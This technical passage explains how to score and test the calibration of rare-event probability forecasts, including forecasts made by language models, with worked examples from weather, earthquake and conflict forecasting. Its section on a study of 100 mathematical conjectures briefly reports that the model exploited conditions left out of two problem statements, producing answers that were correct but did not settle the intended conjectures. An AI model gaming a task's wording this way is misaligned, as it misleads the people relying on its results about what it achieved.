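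Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, give the standard breakdown of the Brier skill score when the reference is the base rate *b*:

skill score = (resolution − reliability) / [*b*(1 − *b*)].

To calculate both terms, the evaluator groups questions by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall base rate. For the volcano forecasters, the base-rate score was 0.24. B had a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.04, which gave a skill score of 0.17. C had a higher resolution, 0.24, but its reliability was 0.22, so its skill score was only 0.08.

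A model can gain skill even when its calibration looks worse in a small sample. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners is elected, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated, but has a Brier skill score of 0.14 and a logarithmic skill score of 0.43 relative to the 1% forecast. They therefore recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration.

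The Brier skill score barely penalizes a model for understating rare risks. If a model always forecasts 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, its expected Brier skill score is −0.008, which would look like a tie with forecasting the base rate. If it always forecasts 10%, its expected score is −0.82. The expected logarithmic skill scores for the same two forecasts are −0.25 and −1.27.

### Which reference forecast

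The same forecasts can have positive or negative skill depending on the reference. Suppose 1,000 questions ask whether conflict will kill at least 1,000 people in a given country and month, 20 resolve yes, and a model has a Brier score of 0.0130. These hypothetical references would give four different verdicts:

| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 2% | 0.0196 | 0.34 |
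| No change from the previous month | 0.0120 | −0.08 |
| Market price | 0.0105 | −0.24 |
| Median of human forecasts made six months earlier | 0.0140 | 0.07 |

The model's forecasts clearly beat the base rate, but assuming that every war would continue and no new one would start would have done slightly better. The comparison with the human median is unfair if the model had access to six months of later news.

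A market price is a hard reference forecast to beat, but a model can match it by copying it. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, and suggest giving the system past market data. That would be a good test of whether the model adds information beyond the price. Testing the model's own estimate, however, requires withholding the price. Market prices are also unavailable for most catastrophes.

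*Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (Kubo, Den and Ishii, 2017) shows how much the choice of reference matters. It evaluates 5,844 daily forecasts made by human forecasters at Japan's space weather centre over 16 years. For flares of at least M-class, the second-strongest class, the forecasts were clearly better than chance. But their skill score relative to persistence, which predicts that today will be like yesterday, was only 0.06. The 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.15, so it is uncertain whether the forecasters' judgement added anything.

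For X-class flares, the strongest, the score was 0.22, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.33. Kubo and colleagues warn against reading this as better judgement, because the score divides by the reference's error rate, which is small for rare events and can make the ratio large. Almost all their other measures showed no clear difference from persistence for these flares.

Before collecting outcomes, an evaluator should choose a main reference forecast that matches the decision. If the user would otherwise rely on a historical rate, that rate is the natural reference. For events that tend to continue, such as wars and epidemics, the report should also include a no-change forecast.

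### Skill scores in small samples

Dividing one score by another causes problems when few events occur. Suppose 100 independent events each have a true probability of 1%, and the reference forecast is a historical base rate of 2%. The table compares a model that correctly forecasts 1% with one that always forecasts 0%.

| Events | Chance of this result | Skill score, stating 1% | Skill score, stating 0% |
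|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 3 or more | 8% | about −0.01 | about −0.03 |

A single event reduces the correct model's skill score from 0.75 to 0.01. Averaged over many such tests, the skill score would be 0.28 for the correct model and 0.36 for a model that always forecasts zero. The skill score is therefore not proper in small samples, even though the Brier score is. Averaging the Brier scores over all the tests before computing the skill score gives about 0.01 for the correct model and 0 for the other, which ranks them correctly.

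Some evaluators use the event rate in the test itself as the reference. That rate wasn't known in advance, and no constant forecast can beat it. If no events happen, the reference has a Brier score of zero and the skill score is undefined. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* found that with very small samples and rare outcomes, a scaled Brier score ranked one method above two others, while the raw Brier score ranked it below them. It advises caution about those cases because the scaling used a base rate from a much larger test set.

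Seismologists have had a similar problem with the parimutuel gambling score, in which forecasters in effect bet against one another on each possible earthquake. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is generally improper. If the true probability is 0.1% and each forecaster plays separately against a reference of 0.4%, a forecast of zero gets the best expected score. They also considered 10,000 places, each with a true probability of 0.1% and a reference of 0.5%. An evaluator using exact intervals would prefer a forecast of one-third of the true probability in 33% of cases, and the correct forecast in less than 0.01%.

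It is safer to report the difference between the model's average score and the reference forecast's, with an interval that accounts for clustered questions, and to use the skill score only to summarize a large set of questions.

### Groups with similar base rates

Pooling questions with different base rates can create apparent skill. Suppose half the questions concern countries where the event happens 30% of the time, and half concern countries where it happens 1% of the time. A model that forecasts each group's base rate has no skill within either group. Forecasting the overall base rate of 15.5% for every question gives a reference score of 0.131, while the model's score is 0.110. The model's pooled skill score is therefore 0.16, all of which comes from the difference in base rates between the two groups.

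Kubo and colleagues dealt with this by dividing their 16 years into four periods, each with a fairly constant rate of flares. The forecasts seemed most skilful in 2003–2005, but they also improved least on persistence in those years, leaving aside one quiet period with too few flares to judge. The high score probably came from flares that continued from day to day.

An evaluator could group the questions by historical base rate, for example below 0.1%, from 0.1% to 1%, from 1% to 10%, and above 10%. Grouping by the model's forecasts instead would put the same question in different groups for different models. If readers need one overall number, the evaluator can weight the groups by importance, fixing the weights before the outcomes are known.

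### Finley's tornado warnings

Some forecasts are yes-or-no warnings, and an evaluator can turn probabilities into warnings by choosing a threshold. The usual cautionary example is John Finley's experimental programme of tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States, whose results he published in 1884.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28 | 72 | 100 |
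| No warning | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Never forecasting a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts that Finley reported accuracies above 95% and that three critical papers followed within six months.

Never warning would have missed all 51 tornadoes, whereas Finley caught 28. The Peirce score takes this into account:

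Peirce score = hit rate − false-alarm rate.

The hit rate is the share of events that had a warning, here 28/51 or 55%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that had a warning, here 72/2,752 or 2.6%. Finley's Peirce score is 0.52, while never warning and always warning both score zero.

The odds ratio is another common measure. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, from an Australian weather research centre, gives it as about 45, which means that the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a warning as after no warning. *Finley Tornados* wrongly describes this figure as the odds that a warning would be a hit instead of a false alarm, though only 28 of the 100 warnings were hits.

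Baggio and Muzy note that for calibrated forecasts, the Peirce score is highest when the forecaster warns whenever the probability exceeds the base rate. Warning on a case with probability *q*, when the base rate is *b*, raises the expected hit rate in proportion to *q*/*b* and the expected false-alarm rate in proportion to (1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*). The first increase is larger when *q* exceeds *b*. At a base rate of 1%, one missed event therefore lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. This might suit a tsunami warning, but if a false alarm is a tenth as bad as a missed event, the user should warn only above about 9%, which would lower the Peirce score.

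### Why most scores fade, and two that do not

When non-events vastly outnumber events, the false-alarm rate is tiny and the Peirce score is almost equal to the hit rate. The hit rate usually falls as events become rarer, so the score does too. Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, explains that most measures necessarily shrink to trivial values as events become rarer, which can give a misleading impression of the forecasts.

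*DPSformer* (Huang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent example, an AI system that predicts whether at least 50 millimetres of rain will fall in six hours. It raised the hit rate to 22%, from 1.3% for a conventional weather model. But the critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, stayed close to zero, rising from 0.012 to 0.067.

Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, measure how quickly performance declines instead. They first set the threshold so that the number of warnings equals the number of events. If *b* is the base rate, the share of all cases that are hits is then roughly *αb*^*β* when *b* is small. Random warnings have *β* = 2, because a warning and an event each have probability *b*. Perfect warnings have *β* = 1. The extremal dependence index (EDI) uses only the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

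EDI = (ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*).

As events become rarer, the index approaches 2/*β* − 1, which is 0 for random warnings and 1 for perfect ones. For rainfall forecasts at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, the index levelled off near two-thirds, which corresponds to *β* = 1.2. The next table shows a hypothetical system with *β* = 1.2 and *α* = 1.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Peirce score | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|
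| 10% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.01% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.67 |

Ferro and Stephenson also define a symmetric version, the SEDI, which stays the same if events and non-events swap labels:

SEDI = [ln *F* − ln *H* − ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − *H*)] / [ln *F* + ln *H* + ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − *H*)].

For a given hit rate and false-alarm rate, neither index changes with the base rate. In one of their examples, a system has a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. When the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, the EDI stays at 0.67 and the SEDI at 0.71, while an older measure, the extreme dependency score, falls from 0.59 to 0.34. A system that always warns also gets a perfect result on the older measure. *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)* (Odak, Perić and Lozuk, 2026) still describes strong dependence on event frequency as a problem with traditional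 measures.

The indices don't solve the problem of having few events. Suppose ten of 1,000 events happen, and five of them are among a model's ten highest forecasts. The EDI is 0.77, with a standard error of 0.11 by Ferro and Stephenson's formula and a rough 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.98. The SEDI is undefined if any cell of the two-by-two table is empty, so it can't be used on a set with no events. The EDI can reach 1 despite false alarms if there are no misses. The limiting value also leaves out *α*, so two systems can approach the same limit even if one catches twice as many of the rarest events as the other.

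Most seriously, the EDI does not measure calibration. Setting the number of warnings equal to the number of events keeps only the order of the stated probabilities, so a model could divide all its forecasts by a hundred and get the same EDI. Ferro and Stephenson recommend reporting the original bias alongside the index, which for Finley means stating that he issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes. For a language model's probabilities, the equivalent is the calibration ratio.

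## Testing calibration when few events occur

The simplest test of calibration adds up the stated probabilities and compares the sum with the number of events that happened. When few events occur, this is often the most informative test available, because any finer test has to divide those events among several groups.

Suppose a model gave a probability of 1% to each of 400 questions, and nine of the events happened. The expected number was four. If the forecasts were correct and the questions were independent, the chance of nine or more events would be about 0.02. The calibration ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. The evaluator finds its 95% interval by dividing the exact Poisson limits for a count of nine, about 4.1 and 17.1, by four. The interval, 1.03 to 4.27, just excludes 1, so the model seems to understate the risk.

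The evidence is weaker if the questions share causes. With 20 clusters of 20 questions and a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, the variance of the count is 2.9 times as large as it would be if the questions were independent. The last column below uses the negative binomial distribution, which allows for extra variance.

| Correlation within clusters | Standard deviation of the count | Excess of five events, in standard deviations | Chance of nine or more |
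|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 0.03 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.1, it would take twelve events to bring the chance below 5%, and a rough 95% interval for the calibration ratio runs from 0.7 to 6.8. The best estimate is still that events happen 2.25 times as often as the model predicts. An evaluator should report that estimate with the wider interval, and shouldn't describe the model as calibrated just because the test did not reject calibration.

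### When the probabilities differ

Real forecasts are rarely all 1%. If the questions are independent, the number of events then follows the Poisson-binomial distribution, which has mean Σ*p* and variance Σ*p*(1 − *p*). A short program can calculate it exactly by adding one question at a time. If P(*k*) is the chance of *k* events so far, then after a new question with probability *p*,

new P(*k*) = (1 − *p*) P(*k*) + *p* P(*k* − 1).

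For three questions with forecasts of 10%, 2% and 1%, this gives an 87.3% chance of no events, 12.4% of one and 0.3% of two or more.

How surprising a count is depends on the individual probabilities as well as their sum. Three questions at 90% and 130 at 1% also give an expected count of four, but the standard deviation is only 1.2 because the three likely events add little uncertainty. Nine events would then be four standard deviations above the expected count.

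Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, as in the earlier example of train delays and dam failures. An evaluator can catch this by running the same test separately on a few groups of questions chosen in advance, such as wars and epidemics, though each group will have fewer events.

### The earthquake number test

Seismologists have used this kind of test for years. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project, collects forecasts of how many earthquakes will occur in each area and size range. Its number test compares the forecast total with the number of earthquakes observed. CSEP originally based the test on the assumption that this number follows a Poisson distribution.

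Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, checked that assumption against a century of Italian records. Across 20 five-year periods, the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.95 had a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.73. A Poisson distribution has equal mean and variance, so the observed variance was 2.8 times the Poisson value, much as it was for the clustered questions above. Four of the 20 counts fell outside the 95% Poisson range, when only one would be expected to.

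They therefore ran the number test with both Poisson and negative binomial limits. One forecast predicted far fewer earthquakes than the others. Over five ten-year periods, the test rejected it four times with the Poisson limits and never with the negative binomial limits. But the forecast was too low, and both versions of the test rejected it with 57 years of data and 83 earthquakes. Allowing for clustering prevents false alarms, but real errors then take longer to detect.

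Very few events can be enough to reveal a large error. Only three qualifying earthquakes occurred between 1988 and 1992, yet six forecasts failed the test because they predicted too many. They had been calibrated on a different magnitude scale from the one used in the test. A language model that answers 0.5 for a probability of 0.5% makes a similar mistake, and a test comparing the sum of its probabilities with the number of events would expose it just as quickly.

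The sizes of earthquakes were much harder to test. No forecast failed the size test on 57 years of data, but four failed on 106 years, mainly because they had assigned too little probability to the largest earthquakes, including three above magnitude 7. Comparing forecasts with one another may take less time. *Evaluation of a decade-long prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* (Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, 2024) found that the ranking of the models stayed stable over ten years of new data.

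The negative binomial may not be wide enough either. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) reports that real earthquake counts have even heavier tails. *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better* (2019) describes CSEP's plan to let forecasters state the whole distribution of counts. An evaluator could do the same with a language model by asking how likely it is that none, one, two or more of the 400 events will happen. The answers would show how much clustering the model's forecast implies, so the evaluator would not have to assume a correlation.

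### Reliability diagrams and their bins

A reliability diagram shows whether calibration varies with the stated probability. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points above it mean that events happened more often than forecast.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the share of questions in each bin:

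ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) |average forecast in bin *b* − observed frequency in bin *b*|.

For rare events, ECE can be low even when the forecasts are poor. The 400-question record has one bin, with an average forecast of 1% and an observed frequency of 2.25%. Its ECE is 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points, although events happened more than twice as often as forecast.

Chance also pushes ECE upwards, because absolute gaps can't cancel. If the 400 forecasts of 1% were perfectly calibrated and independent, the expected ECE would be 0.4 percentage points with one bin. Suppose the forecasts differed very slightly, so that software split them into ten bins of 40. The expected number of events in each bin would then be 0.4, but the actual number must be whole. The perfectly calibrated model's expected ECE would rise to 1.3 points, slightly above the miscalibrated model's ECE with a single bin.

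The problem remains when events are somewhat more common. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) tested models on 452 questions about sudden rises in a disruption index, 10.4% of which resolved yes. GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.130 and a worse Brier score than the historical base rate. A model they trained for the task had an ECE of 0.053. If the questions had fallen evenly into ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have had an ECE of roughly 0.03 by chance. GPT-5's error is clearly larger, but much of the trained model's error could be noise.

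The choice of bins can even decide the result of a formal test. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is common in medicine, adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, applied it to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, using 80 reasonable ways of choosing the bins. For a single set of predictions, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have chosen bins that led the test to reject calibration or bins that didn't.

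Rare events cause a further problem because the expected counts in the denominator are tiny. A bin of 40 questions at 0.1% has an expected count of 0.04 events. If one event happens, that bin adds 23 to the total, which alone exceeds the 5% threshold of 18.3 for ten bins. Yet even if the model is calibrated, such a bin has a 4% chance of containing at least one event.

### Making the diagram usable

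Equal-width bins work poorly for rare events because a bin from 0% to 10% combines forecasts of 0.01% with forecasts a thousand times as high. Logarithmic bins, such as 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, separate these forecasts. The diagram also needs logarithmic axes, and a bin with no events needs a label because zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. The evaluator can print the expected and observed event counts below each bin so that readers can see when a point is based on a single event.

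Consistency bars show how far the points could stray by chance. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) defines consistency bands as the range in which the plotted curve should fall if the forecasts are calibrated. To compute the bars, the evaluator treats the stated probabilities as true, simulates outcomes for every question, redraws the diagram and repeats this a thousand times or more. For a bin of 100 independent questions at 1%, the bar runs from 0% to 3%. The outcomes in each cluster should be simulated together, or the bars will be too short.

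Isotonic regression removes the need to choose bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) uses it to draw reliability diagrams, so everyone who analyses the same data gets the same diagram. The method assumes only that events do not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. It sorts the questions by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency falls from one group to the next.

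Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 3% to four groups of 100 questions, and the groups have 0, 2, 1 and 4 events. The observed frequency drops from 2% in the second group to 1% in the third, so the method merges these two groups and assigns both a frequency of 1.5%. The final curve goes through 0%, 1.5%, 1.5% and 4%.

This makes the diagram reproducible, but it doesn't make up for having few events. With nine events, the curve can have at most ten different levels. If the question with the single highest forecast resolves yes, the curve ends at 100%, even if that forecast was 5%. For the 400 forecasts of 1%, the curve is one point, and isotonic regression adds nothing to the sum-versus-count test.

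### The useful forecaster who looks miscalibrated

A forecaster can also look well calibrated on a diagram while providing very little information. In the papal conclave example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% has an ECE of zero. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the others. If a front-runner wins, anyone preparing for the result will have learned more from the second forecaster, but that forecaster's ECE is worse. The observed frequency is 20% among the front-runners and 0% among the rest, so the ECE is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about one percentage point.

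The second forecaster would have looked miscalibrated whatever the outcome. Either one of the five front-runners in the 10% bin wins or none does, so the observed frequency is 20% or 0%. If the forecasts are right, each result has about a 50% chance, and the frequency would settle near 10% only over many conclaves. The sum-versus-count test doesn't help either, because everyone knows in advance that exactly one cardinal will become pope.

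The same thing happens with questions about which of fifty countries will have a coup. A model that gives five countries a higher probability may look worse calibrated than one that gives all fifty the base rate. An evaluator who reports calibration should therefore also report a proper score and a measure of discrimination.

### Recalibration with an intercept and a slope

With enough events, an evaluator can estimate how to correct the forecasts. The standard method fits a straight line on the log-odds scale, where *p* is the stated probability and *q* is the corrected one:

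ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

Perfect calibration means an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. If the slope is 1, a positive intercept raises the odds of every event by the same factor. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0, a forecast of 10% becomes 15%, while a forecast of 0.1% becomes 0.4%. The correction is proportionally largest for the smallest probabilities, which have the fewest events to support it.

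Estimating the slope requires forecasts that differ, but every forecast in the 400-question record is the same. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is 0.82, which raises a 1% forecast to 2.25%. Applying the full correction to new forecasts would be rash, because clustering makes the evidence for it weak. A hierarchical model can apply only part of it. Any improvement has to be measured on new questions, since a correction will always appear to work on the data used to fit it.

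There are many statistical tests of whether the intercept differs from 0 and the slope from 1, or whether forecasts are miscalibrated in some other way. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, compared about thirty and recommended combining several powerful ones with a visual check of the calibration plot. For rare events, the choice of test often matters less. Spiegelhalter's z-test, which the comparison included, weights each gap between outcome and forecast by 1 − 2*p*. When every *p* is close to zero, the weights are all close to 1, and the result is almost the same as comparing the sum of the forecasts with the number of events.

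### Testing while the outcomes arrive

Evaluators of rare-event forecasts may wait years for results, and they will want to test calibration before all the results are in. Testing repeatedly with ordinary p-values raises the false alarm rate. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of a large sample, and stops at the first significant result, has a false alarm rate of about 14%.

E-values solve this problem. The evaluator chooses an alternative probability *q* before each outcome and starts with a score of 1. If the event happens, the score is multiplied by *q*/*p*, and if it does not, by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). When the stated probability *p* is correct, the expected factor is

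*p* × *q*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1.

The score therefore does not tend to grow if the model is calibrated. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops such tests for forecasts of whole distributions. The tests use the result that, if the forecasts are calibrated, this kind of score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator looks. An evaluator can reject calibration as soon as the score reaches 20.

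For the 400-question record, suppose the evaluator chose *q* = 3% in advance. Each event triples the score and each non-event lowers it by about 2%, so it takes 54 non-events to cancel one event. After nine events and 391 non-events, the score is 6.7, which is not enough to reject. The best constant *q* in hindsight, 2.25%, would give only 10.3. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.02 on the same data, so a test that allows early looks loses some power. Henzi and colleagues also found this in simulations, where a version of the e-value test for yes-or-no events detected fewer errors than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

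The order of events affects when the evaluator can stop. If seven of the nine events had come in the first 200 questions, the score would have reached about 43 by then, and the evaluator could have rejected calibration. A score of 6.7 is still useful, because the evaluator can continue from it with next year's questions. With an ordinary p-value, deciding to collect more data because the first result looked promising would invalidate the test.

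The simple product is valid only if each stated probability is still correct given the outcomes already counted, which may not hold for twenty questions about one war. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so an evaluator can average the factors within each cluster of related questions and multiply the averages across independent clusters, though this reduces power further. Forecasts that overlap in time cause a similar problem. If a model makes a one-year forecast every month, it makes eleven more before the first one resolves. Arnold and colleagues split such a series into twelve interleaved ones, average their highest scores so far, and raise the threshold by a factor of *e* ln 12, from 20 to about 135.

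### One hundred conjectures

Nine successes were more than enough to test calibration in a study of a language model's forecasts about its own work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known. The model could include only conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. It gave a probability for each on 12 August 2026, then worked on them until 1 September, using web search, computation and several copies of itself running in parallel.

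Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 of the conjectures from the main analysis. Eight had already been solved before the model gave its probabilities, two of them by the model while it was making the list. Three were not clear true-or-false questions. The written versions of the last two left out conditions, and the model exploited the omissions, so its answers were correct but did not settle the conjectures that mathematicians had meant. The model solved nine of the remaining 87. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the solutions, though some of them assume known geometric results.

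| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solutions implied | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22.1 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 11.8 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The average stated probability was 0.617, which implied 53.67 expected solutions, while the success rate was 0.103. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by answering 50% every time.

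The 400-question record also had nine events and left the conclusion in doubt, but here the gap between the forecasts and the outcomes is far larger than the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, and even the upper end is less than a third of the average forecast. If the forecasts were correct and the outcomes independent, the number of solutions would have a standard deviation of about 4.4, which puts nine about ten standard deviations below the expected 53.67. Khaitan and colleagues use the Poisson-binomial distribution to calculate that the chance of nine or fewer solutions is 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴.

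That figure is too extreme, because some conjectures were closely related. One argument solved two linked problems. The paper groups the 92 conjectures that were open at the start into 66 blocks of related problems. If every block had been solved or missed as a whole, the variance would roughly double, and the gap would still be about seven standard deviations. A correlation of about 0.28 between all the problems would reduce the gap to two standard deviations. The correlation could be that high if the forecaster was very unsure of its general ability, and one run of one model can't rule this out. Even so, someone who had planned for 54 solutions would have got nine.

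The selection rule does not explain the gap either, because calibrated forecasts are calibrated in every range, including above 50%. But because of this rule, the study gives no information about problems that the model would have rated at 5%, let alone about its forecasts of wars or pandemics.

The model ranked the conjectures better than it estimated their probabilities, but the evidence for the ranking is much weaker. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole blocks of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC on the 92 conjectures ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from random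 ranking. The paper also does not establish that the model gave each problem the same effort, so it may have worked harder on the ones it rated highly.

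## Pooling evidence with a hierarchical model

The 400-question record used earlier to test calibration had nine events, while the forecasts implied four. Suppose its questions divide evenly into wars, epidemics, industrial accidents and cyberattacks, with 5, 2, 2 and 0 events. Each domain has 100 forecasts of 1%, which imply one event, so the calibration ratios are also 5, 2, 2 and 0. An evaluator who corrected each domain by its own ratio would multiply the model's war forecasts by five and reduce its cyberattack forecasts to zero.

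An evaluator who combines all the questions gets a ratio of 2.25 for every domain, which ignores any real difference between them. The outcomes don't show which approach is right, because if all four domains had the same true ratio, counts at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time.

Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It estimates each domain's ratio partly from its own events and partly from those of the other domains.

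| Domain | Events | Ratio from the domain alone (95% interval) | Ratio after partial pooling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 5 | 5.0 (1.6 to 11.7) | 3.6 (1.5 to 6.7) |
| Epidemics | 2 | 2.0 (0.2 to 7.2) | 2.1 (0.6 to 4.6) |
| Industrial accidents | 2 | 2.0 (0.2 to 7.2) | 2.1 (0.6 to 4.6) |
| Cyberattacks | 0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 3.7) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.0) |

### Deriving the estimate

The pooled figures come from a gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers, with a shape of 2.25 and a rate of 1. Let *c* be a domain's true calibration ratio, *E* the number of events its forecasts imply and *k* the number that happen. If the events are rare and independent, *k* has roughly a Poisson distribution with mean *cE*, and the probability of the observed count is proportional to *c*^*k* *e*^(−*cE*). A gamma prior with shape *s* and rate *t* has a density proportional to *c*^(*s* − 1) *e*^(−*tc*).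 Multiplying the two gives

*c*^(*s* + *k* − 1) *e*^(−(*t* + *E*)*c*).

This is another gamma distribution, with shape *s* + *k* and rate *t* + *E*. Its mean is the pooled estimate:

estimated ratio = (*s* + *k*)/(*t* + *E*).

For wars, this is (2.25 + 5)/(1 + 1), or about 3.6. The prior has the same effect as an earlier record in which *s* events happened and the forecasts implied *t*. The estimate is also a weighted average of the prior mean, *s*/*t*, and the domain's own ratio, *k*/*E*, with weights proportional to *t* and *E*. Here *t* and *E* are both 1, so each ratio gets half the weight. If the war forecasts had implied ten events, the domain's own ratio would get ten-elevenths of the weight.

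In the next table, the prior mean stays at 2.25 and only the strength of the prior changes. The last column shows the probability of the four observed counts under each prior, relative to their probability when the domains are lumped together.

| Rate of the prior | Wars | Epidemics and accidents | Cyberattacks | Relative probability of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
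| 1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.14 |
| Unlimited (lumping) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |

Rates of 1 and 4 fit equally well, and neither fits much better than lumping the data together. Whether the estimate for wars is 3.6 or 2.8 therefore depends on the evaluator's choice of prior.

The prior mean of 2.25 is also the overall ratio, 9/4, so the calculation uses the same nine events twice. This makes the pooled intervals too narrow. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prior before seeing any outcomes. For example, a prior with a shape and rate of 1 has a mean of 1, which corresponds to good calibration on average, and gives estimates of 3.0, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

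Related questions weaken the evidence further. If clustering inflates the variance of the counts by a factor of 2.9, as in the earlier example, dividing both *k* and *E* by 2.9 roughly corrects for this. With the original prior, the estimates become 3.0, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.7.

### The general model

Real forecasts vary in size, and one record may contain forecasts from several language models. A hierarchical model can deal with both. It estimates the average and spread of the domains' errors along with the errors themselves. If *p* is the stated probability and *q* is the true one,

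ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *u* + *v*.

Each domain has its own intercept *a* and slope *b*, each cluster of related questions has its own term *u*, and each language model has its own term *v*. The hierarchical model treats the values of each term as draws from a common normal distribution.

In this formula, *a* describes the error at a forecast of 50%, far from any rare event. It is easier to choose priors after subtracting the log-odds of 1%, about −4.6, from both log-odds. The intercept then describes the error at a forecast of 1%, and perfect calibration still means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. These priors are a reasonable starting point:

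| Quantity | What it describes | Starting prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average intercept | The typical error at a forecast of 1% | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Spread of intercepts | How much that error differs between domains | Half-normal, scale 0.5 |
| Average slope | Whether forecasts are too extreme (below 1) or too cautious (above 1) | Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.25 |
| Spread of slopes | How much the slope differs between domains | Half-normal, scale 0.2 |
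| Spread of clusters | How strongly related questions resolve the same way | Half-normal, scale 1.5 |
| Spread of models | How much the error differs between language models | Half-normal, scale 0.5 |

A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) considers a scale of 0.5 reasonable for differences in log-odds between groups. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) gives this prior's median as 0.337 and its 95% interval as 0.016 to 1.12. If the spread is 0.337, 95% of domains have odds within a factor of about two of the typical domain's, and this factor rises to about nine if the spread is 1.12. *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* (2016) suggests a scale of 1 if the evaluator thinks even larger differences are possible.

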